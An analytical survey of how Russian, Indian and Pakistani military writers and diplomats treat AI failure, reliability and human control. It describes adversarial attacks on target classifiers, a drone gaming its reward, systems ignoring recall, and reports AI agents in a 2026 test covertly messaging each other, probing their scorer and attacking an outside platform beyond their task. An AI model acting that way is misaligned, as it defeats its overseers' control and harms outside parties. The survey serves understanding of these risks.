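# How Militaries Outside the English-Speaking World Write About AI Risk and Reliability

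## What counts as an AI failure, and what military writing can show

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks people normally associate with human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, steering a drone without a pilot or ranking possible targets. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that no definition is universally agreed. Some of this software is part of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some is decision-support software, which recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Much of it is used for logistics, training or maintenance.

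English-language institutes have drawn up several lists of what can go wrong with AI. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) mentions two of them. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, sorted the risks into legal and ethical, operational, and strategic ones from the point of view of the United States. Two British institutes sorted them by the stage of a system's life at which they arise. Officers and scholars in Russia, India, Pakistan, Türkiye, Israel, Azerbaijan and the Gulf states write with other wars and neighbours in mind, so comparing their work requires a vocabulary that does not depend on any one country's worries.

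### Five kinds of failure

Puscas, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), made another list of AI risks to lay the groundwork for confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or information exchange that lower the risk of conflict caused by misunderstanding. The technical half of the list has three groups: the safety of the technology, attacks on it, and people's interaction with it. The problems in the safety group need quite different remedies. Splitting that group into malfunction, weak performance in new conditions, and misalignment, while keeping the other two groups, gives five kinds of failure.

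A malfunction is a failure of reliability, which is how consistently a system does what its makers specified under the conditions they specified. For example, a fire-control program might freeze on a clear day, with a rocket within its intended range, and let the rocket through. The cause may be a coding error, a worn sensor or badly labelled training data. Engineers can often reproduce such a fault on a test bench and then repair it.

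A system can also do everything its makers promised and still fail when its surroundings change. Such a system lacks robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. In Puscas's example, a surveillance drone near a contested border gets lost over a mix of mountains, lakes and villages and flies into the neighbouring country's airspace. Its navigation software had been trained on real footage and simulated trips, but the landscape that day was too different from both. Machine-learning researchers call such a gap between training data and field data a distributional shift. It tends to come as a surprise because the system may have performed excellently in familiar conditions.

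An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of data or inputs that makes an AI system err. Puscas imagines an intruder who tampers with the "enemy" and "non-enemy" labels in an armed drone's data, so that the drone mistakes civilian buses for military vehicles. An attacker might get the same result without breaking into the system, by painting military insignia on the buses and odd markings on the real military trucks. Researchers have 3-D-printed a turtle that an image classifier identified as a rifle. Others hid whole military aircraft from an automatic detector by adding patterned patches to aerial images, though they did not test printed patches on a real aircraft. Such attacks can be easy to build. In one study Puscas cites, making several versions took an afternoon, and each needed fewer than 20 lines of code. Defenders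 can retrain a model on examples of an attack, but a model that fits one attack too closely may perform worse against the next.

People can misuse a working system or trust a faulty one. A commander might, for example, choose targets with a program made for counting vehicles from the air. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the bus scenario, the remote operators approve the strike when the drone reports a high confidence score during a fast-moving operation. A long good record makes this bias worse, since operators who have seen nothing go wrong for months react late when something does. Distrust can also cause delays. Operators who discover that someone has fooled the target-recognition software may switch it off altogether and then need more time to find the legitimate target.

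Misalignment is harder to spot, because nothing has broken and nobody has interfered. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers or commanders intended. In reinforcement learning, for instance, designers give the system a numerical reward that stands in for their purpose, and the system learns to maximise that number. A surveillance drone rewarded for every military truck it detects may circle one small area and report the same truck again and again. Engineers call this reward hacking. They catch many cases in training, but Puscas thinks it impractical to assume that they can always prevent it. Loss of control is a separate problem, in which people can no longer correct, stop or recall the system. The drone in this example is misaligned but still under control if it returns when recalled, and out of control if it ignores the order. A well-designed drone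 can also get out of control if its radio link fails.

A civilian example comes from July 2026, when the American company OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents through a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that they joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task.

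### What a percentage leaves out

An operator told that a system is "95% accurate" cannot judge how far to trust its alarms without also knowing how rare the targets are.

Take a classifier with 95% sensitivity, which means that it flags 95 of every 100 real targets, and 95% specificity, which means that it correctly leaves alone 95 of every 100 other objects. Suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles, and 1 in 100 is a military target. Of the 100 targets it flags 95. Of the 9,900 tractors, buses and lorries it wrongly flags 5%, which makes 495. It has raised 590 alarms, and the share that is right is

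95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

About five in six alarms are false. That share depends heavily on how common targets are in the area. Where 1 vehicle in 10 is a target, 68% of the same classifier's alarms are right, but where 1 in 1,000 is, only about 2% are. A system that did well against an armoured column in open desert can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a city without malfunctioning. If 1 vehicle in 100 is a target and sensitivity is unchanged, designers would have to raise specificity to about 99% for half the alarms to be right, and to about 99.95% for 95% of them to be right.

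A second check helps if its errors are independent of those of the first. If another sensor with the same error rates checks the 590 flagged vehicles, about 90 targets and 25 other vehicles remain, so 78% of the remaining alarms are correct. But a decoy that fools one camera will probably fool the camera next to it. An operator who approves whatever the machine scores highly doesn't provide a second check either, which is why automation bias matters so much more when targets are rare. Too many false alarms can also make operators trust the software too little. Puscas notes that they are a major obstacle to relying on target-recognition software.

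Test results have a limit of their own. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so at the customary 95% confidence, the testers can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean around 100 failures in 10,000 flights. A single failure among the 300 trials would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. When no trials fail, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so getting below one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and getting below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

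All this holds only for conditions like those of the trials. Three hundred flights over a dry range in summer are weak evidence of how a system will perform in sleet or smoke, and weaker evidence of how it will perform against an enemy who studies it and chooses the inputs that defeat it. Retraining produces a different model, so strictly the count should start again. An author who calls a weapon reliable should therefore state the number of trials, the conditions, and the proportion of objects that were real targets. Lawyers need the same figures. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. A large part of this check, usually called an Article 36 review, concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. A reviewer has little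 basis for judging this without knowing how often a classifier mistakes a bus for a truck.

### Who is writing, and for whom

Figures of that sort seldom reach the public. Outsiders mostly have prose, and what they can learn from it depends on who wrote it.

Doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a military fights. A manual that requires an officer to confirm every strike is good evidence of how the institution wants its people to work and what it could discipline them for, but weak evidence of what they do under fire with thirty seconds to decide. Approval also takes time, so doctrine can lag well behind equipment.

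Officers, engineers and academics can write more freely in professional journals under their own names. China, included here only for comparison, is an example. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles published by military officers, defence engineers and scholars between 2020 and 2022. Many of the writers worried that China's armed forces still lagged behind those of the United States in developing and fielding AI, which a government would be unlikely to volunteer in an official statement. In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, Bresnick stresses another of their fears, that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

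Such an article shows that an idea circulates among professionals and that an editor was willing to print it, but not whether the general staff agrees. Writers' motives also vary. An officer who dwells on the weaknesses of their own side's AI may want a larger budget, and one who lists AI's dangers in general terms may be summarising foreign literature. A concern that different writers raise in many articles over several years is stronger evidence than one striking paragraph.

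Think-tank papers are less closely tied to the armed forces. They often set out an argument and its sources most fully, but they are the least reliable guide to what a military has decided. Their sponsors and intended readers also matter. For example, the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft supported the programme behind Puscas's study. An institute that publishes in English may be addressing foreign governments as much as its own.

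Diplomatic statements have an authority that journal articles lack. They are evidence of what a government will defend in front of other governments and which rules it might accept. But diplomats write them for negotiations, where a state gains little by describing its own accidents. A state that wants a treaty has reason to stress the dangers, while one that makes or uses the weapons has reason to argue that existing law is enough.

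### One question to every state

Three international processes produce many of these statements. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces their recent course. In the first, the parties to the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that works by consensus. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that all 128 parties agreed in November 2026 to elaborate an international instrument over the next two years. The second is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), initiated by the Netherlands and South Korea, where governments have discussed military AI more broadly,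 outside the UN, since 2023. The third is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding 2023 text led by the United States that other governments can endorse.

These processes yield statements on different questions, from whichever governments chose to take part. The UN General Assembly put one question to all states. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, adopted on 24 December 2024, was its first on military AI, according to UNODA. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of all member and observer states on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses to international peace and security, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It wanted the work to complement that of the CCW experts. The restriction is useful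 for comparing attitudes to failure because it draws governments away from positions they have repeated for a decade and towards intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber defence and logistics.

UNODA sent out the request on 12 February 2025 and set 11 April as the cut-off for printing. The Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2025, document A/80/78), followed in June. It summarizes what states wrote and reproduces the submissions in annexes. Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions, including 31 from member states. The rest came from bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society groups, universities and industry. A similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024 drew replies from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have more developed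 positions on those weapons, or more capacity to write about them.

The 31 include Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, but not Türkiye, Azerbaijan or the Arab monarchies of the Gulf. A government missing from the printed annex may still have replied, because UNODA keeps late replies in its online library.

The replies are about as comparable as public statements get, because governments wrote them in response to the same request within the same two months. But India's and Israel's replies each take up about a page, Russia's about four and Pakistan's about five, and a short reply may leave out a risk only for lack of space. The request asked about international peace and security, so governments will tend to write about escalation and arms races before they write about how sensors perform in fog. Two governments that name the same danger in the same words may also have both found those words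 in a UNIDIR briefing note, which gave states a set of considerations and a reading list to help them formulate their views.

The summary is a poor substitute for the annexes because it attributes views to "several States" and names almost none of them. Some of its terms also fit more than one of the five kinds of failure. "Unintended behaviour, diverging from design parameters", which it lists as a technological risk, could describe either a malfunction or misalignment. "Loss of human control", another listed concern, is even more ambiguous. It can mean that people are unable to stop a system, or that a government has chosen to leave a decision to one. States also disagree about what human control is, meaning the ways in which people direct, limit, supervise and stop a military system, so two states can deplore its loss and have different events in mind.

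### Secrecy, translation and loose labels

Armed forces have strong reasons to hide what their systems cannot do, since an enemy could use the information. *The Very Long Game*, a collection of 25 national studies of defence AI, relies on open sources and expert interviews and describes the situation in late 2023 and early 2024. The countries mostly described even their goals for AI in generic terms, such as faster decisions and larger datasets, and they are probably vaguer still about failure. The collection has chapters on Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye, but none on Pakistan, Azerbaijan or any Arab Gulf state, so outside research is thinnest on some of the countries whose militaries may also publish little. If a military has published nothing on data poisoning, an outside reader cannot tell whether it has a classified manual on the subject or has never considered it.

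Translation blurs distinctions that separate the five kinds of failure. The Russian word *bezopasnost'* covers both safety and security, so a sentence about the *bezopasnost'* of AI may concern accidents, enemy attacks or both. *Kontrol'* usually means checking or monitoring, and *upravlenie* means steering or commanding, so a Russian author who asks for human *kontrol'* over a weapon may be asking for less than an English reader assumes. Ministries also prepare official English versions for foreigners, and these may soften or omit parts of the original.

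The usual labels for these countries fit badly. Analysts often use "middle powers" for states other than the United States and China that have significant armed forces, but they seldom apply the term to Russia, which has a nuclear arsenal and a permanent seat on the Security Council. Türkiye is also hard to classify, because it belongs to NATO and takes part in the alliance's work on AI. Language doesn't clearly separate these countries from the English-speaking world either. Much Indian military writing is in English, and its writers can read American and British doctrine without a translator. When an Indian officer and an American one describe a risk in the same terms, the similarity may come from shared reading as easily as from shared experience.

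## Russia: risk in the military journals and at the United Nations

*Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought) is the flagship journal of the Russian General Staff. In April 2021 it published a primer on AI in future wars by Vasily Burenok, a reserve major general and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. Burenok previously headed the Defence Ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which studies what weapons Russia should develop and buy. Fink reviewed the article for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (2021). She found much of the Russian media coverage of military AI breathless and counted Burenok among the few who analyse the subject seriously.

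### Burenok's eight problems

Burenok complains that Russian journalists and military writers call almost anything with a simple control program AI. He uses "automated" for systems that follow algorithms people wrote in advance. An AI system, in his usage, makes decisions from incomplete information in uncertain and fast-changing situations, learns as it goes, and can reprogram itself when it meets a situation its makers did not provide for. A drone that recognises trucks with a neural network trained at the factory and never updated in the field would probably not meet this demanding standard.

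He expects engineers to automate weapons sooner than command. A weapon has a narrow task, but a commander faces situations that do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms for all of them. He thinks that for now automation can only prepare information for a commander, who then decides. The difficulty resembles distributional shift, since past battles are poor training data for the next one.

Burenok also lists five unsolved problems, but they are obstacles to building military AI rather than ways it fails. For example, engineers have yet to formalise how people reason in combat or build a system that understands an order an officer improvises in mortal danger. He ends by warning that if a designer lets even the most perfect system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms, both the designer and all of humanity are taking "a very risky path". Burenok defines AI partly by its ability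 to change its own algorithms, so the warning applies to the technology he wants developed.

He was more specific later that year in *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (2021), an article in his academy's journal based on a talk at the Army-2021 forum. He described eight problems and gave several of them nicknames.

Two of the problems concern compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). A system must observe all of the law's limits, and it must be humane towards medical staff, the wounded, people who surrender and survivors of shipwrecks. Burenok asks what signs a machine would use to tell fighters from civilians in the same place, but gives no answer. The "problem of the judge" is that it is unclear whom to try for a war crime if software made the decision. Until now, he writes, courts could always find the person who committed or ordered the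 crime, as at Nuremberg. Some specialists would hold the commander responsible, but Burenok doubts that this is right, because a commander cannot control such a system, especially a "strong" AI (one close to human intelligence). The "bad parent" is a developer who ignores IHL from the start, perhaps on behalf of a rogue state or a terrorist group.

Burenok also warns that hackers might insert malicious code that distorts an AI's behaviour. Some specialists believe that a strong AI would repel hackers unaided, but he says there is no convincing evidence for this, as no strong AI exists. A strong AI might lose its "mental stability", as a person can, under jamming, electromagnetic radiation, explosions, bullets and shrapnel. Because it could improve itself, someone would have to find a way to keep the improvement within permitted limits, a problem he calls "bad upbringing". Finally, he worries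 that soldiers may see little point in keeping up their skills if AI does most of the work.

The list is broad but uneven. Burenok includes hacking, one form of adversarial attack, but not deceptive inputs, such as misleading paint on a vehicle. "Mental stability" covers both damaged hardware and a working program that receives inputs unlike its training data, though these need different remedies. "Bad upbringing" is closest to loss of control, but he raises it only for machines that do not exist yet. He does not consider that a much simpler system could pursue the wrong goal because someone specified it badly.

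His evidence is also weaker than his questions. He cites American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, including one on a Yemeni wedding procession, to show that existing systems with elements of AI do not comply with the law of war. People flew those drones remotely and chose the targets, so the strikes are poor evidence about AI, though they may be evidence of bad intelligence or bad judgement.

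Burenok wants compulsory safeguards. Following other specialists, he calls for an international agreement and for national rules on how to develop, test and field military AI. He dismisses the Pentagon's ethical principles as a declaration of good intentions with no mechanism for carrying them out. He counts four principles, but the Pentagon adopted five in February 2020, and the missing one is reliability. He cites a Russian news article for them, so the omission may not be his own.

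### Who answers for a system that learns

In August 2022, six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, *Voennaya Mysl* published an article by E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer and colonel of justice, on the legal regulation of military AI. CNA, an American research organisation, published an English translation in its newsletter *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022).

Glukhov uses Burenok's definition to argue that the law has a gap. If a program changes itself after delivery, its developer cannot be held responsible for what it has become. The operator cannot be held fully responsible either, because people cannot control a machine whose rules they do not know. By Glukhov's account, Russia had no special rules on military AI at the time, and its constitution forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not an offence when they committed it. A military robot might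 therefore do serious harm for which nobody is liable.

He would close the gap by having the law settle in advance what machines may do. The law should list the decisions that only a person may take and the weapons that must never have AI. It should also define when a system may act without waiting for approval, for example when a missile or drone is approaching a command post. He leaves open whether a system could ever decide alone when attacking. The law should also specify when a system must break off an attack, for instance when the enemy raises a white flag or when the system classifies its target as a non-combatant. The last condition protects civilians only if the system classifies them correctly.

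Glukhov describes something very like automation bias, though he does not use the term. He writes that a computer analyses so much faster than a person that its operator may end up pressing whatever button it recommends, like "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon". He suggests defining the conditions under which operators may reject the machine's advice without legal consequences. This is a good suggestion because it addresses incentives, which training alone would not change. Officers can blame the software for a mistake only if they followed its advice, so they have a reason not to overrule it.

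Glukhov agrees with Elon Musk that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he does not oppose its military use, and he expects the winner of the AI race to gain a critical military advantage. The General Staff's journal was willing to print his call for much stricter regulation in wartime, though his proposals are one colonel's opinion.

### Risk indicators for headquarters

*Methodology for assessing risks of artificial intelligence technologies application* (Nikolaev and Abramov, 2025) deals with the work of analysts at a headquarters. These analysts don't fire weapons, but if software misreads the reports they rely on, a strike may still go to the wrong place. Nikolaev and Abramov both teach or do research at the Military University of Radio-Electronics. Nikolaev holds a doctorate in economics, and Abramov teaches foreign languages.

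The paper starts from a theoretical description of risk and treats it as systemic, meaning it depends on the AI system's subsystems and how they affect one another. The paper calls this "codependent risk". It then classifies the probable risks, describes each by its factors and threats, and develops a set of indicators with a procedure for calculating them. The abstract does not include the indicators or the formulas.

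A small calculation, which is not theirs, illustrates why codependence matters. Suppose that the data reaching an analyst are corrupt in 5% of cases. With good data the analyst draws a wrong conclusion 2% of the time, and with corrupt data 40% of the time. The overall share of wrong conclusions is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039,

or about 4%. Corrupt data account for half of these errors although they occur in only one case in twenty. Someone who tested the analyst on clean data alone would report an error rate of 2% and might spend money on better training, when cleaning up the data would do more good.

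Nikolaev and Abramov's topic excludes weapons, and their abstract mentions no trials or field data. If the full article also has no such data, that would matter more than the exclusion of weapons. An index that combines experts' scores of dangers is useful for deciding what to fix first, but a commander needs counts of actual errors to know how often the software will be wrong.

Six of the paper's eleven references have the word "reliability" in their titles, in Russian or English, and another is a European Union report on the robustness and explainability of AI. Reliability and explainability are two of the terms that Russian diplomats reject at the UN.

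### A decade of journal articles

Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, give some idea of how typical such worries are. For Russia, they used a database of military periodicals from January 2014 to October 2024, along with foreign-policy journals, official documents and news. For China, they used books, academic articles and military newspapers from the same period. They coded what the writers said about AI, grouped it by theme and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared beliefs behind a country's idea of warfare. They identified seven for Russia and six for China.

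Russian writers expect AI to improve command and to fill the battlefield with robots. They think it could let a weaker side offset a stronger one cheaply and give its owner superiority in information. Some estimate that it might make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. They also expect it to affect nuclear deterrence and consider it essential to Russia's sovereignty as a great power. None of these assumptions is about AI failing. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than an opportunity, but the threat is largely what rivals could do with it, such as disarming Russia's nuclear forces or leaving the country behind technologically.

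Russian authors mostly give AI a supporting role in command, while Chinese authors often imagine people and machines joined in a "hybrid intelligence". This difference may help explain why loss of control is not more prominent in Russian writing, since someone who thinks of AI as an assistant has less reason to ask whether it could get out of control.

Puranen and Kukkola also note that Russian military scholars have pointed to ethical and normative risks since the early 2020s. They cite an article by Galkin and Stepanov on the *bezopasnost'* of military AI, published in the same issue of *Voennaya Mysl* as Burenok's primer, and a 2023 article in which Durnev, Guseva and Kladukhin call for an assessment of AI's risks. The 2023 article appeared in the journal of Burenok's academy, and Durnev had already co-written an article on AI with Burenok. Part of this concern therefore comes from one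 small circle. It is unclear how widespread the concern is outside that circle, because Puranen and Kukkola were looking for shared ideas about warfare and did not count the articles that discuss failure.

*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) describes a more technical doubt. Some researchers linked to the Defence Ministry observe that a neural network's training data is limited to experts' knowledge and official manuals. They argue that the network's solutions will stay within those limits, while a human commander under pressure may do something inventive or reckless that no manual contains. This is a reasonable argument against replacing commanders, but the researchers treat the network's weakness as a lack of imagination. In an unfamiliar situation, a network can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, which is more dangerous than giving an unimaginative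 one.

Ministry officials told the public that the final decision always belongs to the human commander. Bendett found less agreement among experts, some of whom think the military intends robots to eventually take over combat decisions. He also asked whether a person could still make the correct final decision as war gets faster.

### What the war in Ukraine has added

By 2025 Russian authors had three years of full-scale war to draw on, but the abstract of Nikolaev and Abramov's article mentions neither the war nor a particular failure. Neither does the abstract of *Prospects for the application of robotic complexes (systems) with artificial intelligence* (2025), an article in the National Guard's academic journal about possible uses of robots. Prokofiev's *The Genesis of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), a study from a technical university in Penza, examines autonomous systems on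 which lives depend. Prokofiev writes that research in this field is not yet based on much practical experience.

Civilian academics have written about military AI too. *The Militarisation of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gnatik, 2024) considers its opportunities and risks from a philosophical standpoint, and *The Introduction of Autonomous Digital Platforms in the Military Sphere* (Kovalev, 2025) examines how it changes institutions. But there is no widely known Russian journal article from 2025 or 2026 that explains how a particular AI system failed in Ukraine and draws lessons from the failure. Wartime secrecy is as plausible an explanation as lack of interest. Burenok and Glukhov use foreign examples of remote or autonomous killing: American drones over Pakistan and Yemen, Turkish drones in Libya and a computer-controlled machine gun in Iran.

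The Russian military has been collecting the material for such articles. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports that in 2025 it began systematically gathering data on drone operations and strike results to develop tactical software with AI. With records of what the software identified and what the strike hit, engineers could also calculate error rates under fire, which no test range can supply. Puranen and Kukkola still described AI in 2025 as mostly an "emerging and imaginary element" of the war, but CSIS describes an army that applies AI selectively wherever it helps on the battlefield.

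### The human decision in nuclear command

Russian writers insist most clearly on human decision-making in nuclear command. Oleg Shakirov's literature survey for the European Leadership Network, *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), covers two groups of authors who seldom overlap. Military authors write about equipment and procedures, while scholars of international relations write about strategic stability.

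*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* quotes an example from early warning. Radars and command posts detected a missile launch, but personnel analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether the launch was valid. According to an unsigned summary of the survey on the study site Knowt, this happened in March 2022 and the missile was North Korean. The statements in the next two paragraphs also come from this summary, which is more detailed than the survey's public description but a weaker source.

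Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, distinguished automated systems, which still need people, from automatic ones. The system that delivers launch orders is automated, and he did not expect AI to replace the officers on duty. Yury Anoshko, who heads the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, would let AI do calculations and diagnose radar stations. He insisted that people must decide what to do with the warning data because a software error could have irreversible consequences. Igor Fazletdinov, a military scholar, wanted people to stay in the control loop of nuclear weapons however good AI becomes. The Don-2N radar near Moscow can track more than 100 ballistic targets automatically, but operators still press the button that launches interceptors.

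The line is less clear away from the launch order. Some nuclear missile sites have a remotely controlled gun system called Dym-2, which can also work autonomously. Engineers are still trying to teach such systems to tell friend from foe. The Missile Forces' researchers have also proposed AI for maintenance and logistics, and they first tested one breakdown-prediction network on air-conditioning equipment. The analyst Dmitry Stefanovich considered a fully automatic retaliatory strike technically feasible. He thought people remained in control, but that handing over the decision in advance could be considered again if relations between the nuclear powers got much worse.

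Anoshko's caution makes sense because real attacks are so rare. If software assessed 300 missile tests and space launches a year and correctly identified 99.9% of them as not being attacks, it would still report a nonexistent attack about once every three years. A person who checks each alarm reduces the danger only if they have enough time and some information that did not come through the same software.

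### The controls Russia accepts

In 2022 the Defence Ministry adopted a concept for how the armed forces should develop and use weapons with AI. Russia's 2025 submission to the UN names the concept alongside a passage on how Russian forces learn and observe international humanitarian law, but it does not describe what the concept contains. *No New Rules Needed*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes the concept as internal guidelines on human accountability for these weapons. Bendett knew of one official public document from the ministry that touches on AI across the military. The document, released in March 2023, enshrines human control over many aspects of military AI. He gave no title, so it is unclear whether the document is a version of the concept.

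The submission itself contains much more about control. Russia calls human control an important constraint and names eight means of exercising it:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on the types of target
- limits on how long, over what area and on what scale a system operates
- timely intervention and deactivation
- tests in real operating conditions
- letting only people who have mastered the procedures run the system
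- checks on the production of components and of the finished weapon
- checks on their disposal

The Russian Federation repeated almost the same list in a working paper of June 2026.

Fault tolerance means that a system keeps working after part of it fails. A common design runs three computers and uses the output that at least two of them produce. If each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will fail at the same time about 0.03% of the time. But the design does little against an error that all three share, such as mistaking a certain bus for a military truck.

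Limits on targets, area and duration help even against unforeseen failures. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles will flag about ten if it encounters 200 and about one if it encounters 20. A misaligned weapon would also do less damage inside a small area for half an hour than along a whole front for a day.

Deactivating a weapon is the obvious safeguard against losing control of it. Russia says a weapon's controls should allow intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system". That system could itself be software, so a weapon that no person could stop might still fit this wording. Russia's separate list of ways to reduce risk is stricter, and includes continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission in an emergency. Russia doesn't explain in either paper what a weapon should do when jamming cuts the link. Its officers know jamming well as a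 way to attack drones, and one article in CNA's newsletter contains a plan to jam the control and navigation channels of enemy drones.

The list of risk measures also includes security against unauthorised access, operator training and keeping AI weapons away from non-state groups. Russia does not mention deceptive inputs or operators who trust a machine too much, though tests and training could address both.

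The Russian government is more confident about responsibility than its military writers. It holds that the official who gives a system its mission and orders its use is responsible, and should know enough about how it works. This identifies someone to prosecute, but it doesn't answer Burenok and Glukhov's objection that this person may be unable to control a system that has changed since delivery. They also want new law, but the government told the CCW experts in 2021 that existing law was sufficient, and in June 2026 it still considered talks on restrictions premature.

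### Reliability as a method and as a standard

In the June 2026 paper, Russia uses the word "reliability" in three ways. It quotes the Secretary-General's mention of "reliability, safety and robustness" as an opportunity that AI offers. It lists greater reliability first among the methods of human control. It then says it is inappropriate to bring "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the discussions, arguing that such categories are "subjective, non-legal in nature" and make it harder for states to understand each other. In 2025 it also objected to "predictability" and "meaningful human control", which in its view only politicise the debate.

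These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can order its engineers to build reliable weapons and still refuse to let other governments decide what counts as reliable. Moscow makes this argument when it attacks the idea of "responsible" military AI, objecting that nobody has settled who judges whether a state's use is responsible, or by what criteria. Russia suspects that a group of leading countries wants rules that suit its interests, preserve its freedom of action and hold back development in "undesirable" countries. It therefore calls the REAIM summits destructive and warns against discriminatory export controls. Sanctions on Russia's technology sector make that suspicion easier to understand, whether or not it is correct.

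The charge that the three terms are subjective fits some better than others. Explainability is hard to define, since an explanation that satisfies a programmer may be useless to a gunner. Traceability mostly means keeping records of how people built and used a system, and an inspector can check whether those records exist. Reliability is the easiest to measure because engineers can count failures under stated conditions, and Russia has had a state standard for reliability terms since Soviet times.

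Russia is right that measurement cannot settle how many failures are too many. But IHL requires many similar judgements. It forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm in relation to the expected military advantage, and no treaty sets a number for what counts as excessive. Russia's own lists call for "timely" intervention and "effective" management of a weapon's life cycle, and these terms are no easier to define.

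Russia singles out Article 36 reviews as particularly significant for reducing the risks of new weapons, and those reviews depend on error rates, even though reliability is an engineering term. Glukhov separates technical from legal rules in much the same way as the diplomats do. He writes that technical requirements determine only the desirable parameters of a product, while law binds everyone and the state enforces it. He concludes that Russia needs more law on military AI, whereas the diplomats use the distinction to keep technical terms out of international rules.

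Critics also dispute Russia's claim to defend inclusive talks. The Russian Federation told the UN in 2024 that the CCW was the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons. Yet Moyes (2023), a campaigner, recounts in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* that on the last day of the 2023 session of the convention's expert group, Russia insisted that observer states, international organisations and civil society leave the discussions. Moyes found the resulting report disappointing because it did little to reflect the progress many states had made. Russia could reply that the talks belong to the parties and that outsiders should only advise, but that is a narrower idea of inclusion than the one it uses to criticise REAIM.

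A rule that called for figures, such as the number of trials, their conditions and the errors of each type, could avoid much of the dispute over subjective words. Russia would probably still object to sharing the figures, since it stresses that Article 36 does not oblige states to disclose the results of a review, and it favours a voluntary exchange of good practice.

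## India and Pakistan: evaluating military AI between nuclear rivals

Russian diplomats want to keep the word "reliability" out of international talks on military AI. India has made reliability part of the first principle in its framework for judging military AI, and has offered the framework to other governments as a foundation for regulation. Pakistan has published no comparable framework, but it told the UN much more than India did about how military AI could fail. Both countries have nuclear weapons and dispute their border in Kashmir. In May 2025 they fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones.

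### India's framework for trustworthy AI

On 17 October 2024 in New Delhi, General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff, launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI), along with a set of guidelines, for use by the armed forces. Beside him was Samir Kamat, head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which designs many of India's weapons. According to the government portal IndiaAI, the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory, developed the framework. It has five principles:

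- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

The framework defines criteria for judging whether a system meets these principles, and the guidelines list measures developers should take while building it. Evaluators are meant to use both.

Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, called the framework "risk-based". Such frameworks usually require stricter checks when the possible harm is greater, so software that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes would face lighter checks than software that identifies targets. The launch announcement does not specify the risk levels or who assigns systems to them.

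Chauhan said AI systems must work as intended and withstand enemy attacks. Kamat said reliability and robustness were essential to prevent mission failures and unintended consequences. The officials behind ETAI therefore had at least three kinds of failure in mind: malfunction, weak performance in new conditions and adversarial attack.

DRDO wrote the framework, promised to play a key role in implementing it, and builds some of the systems it would cover. Its engineers know those systems well but have a reason to approve them.

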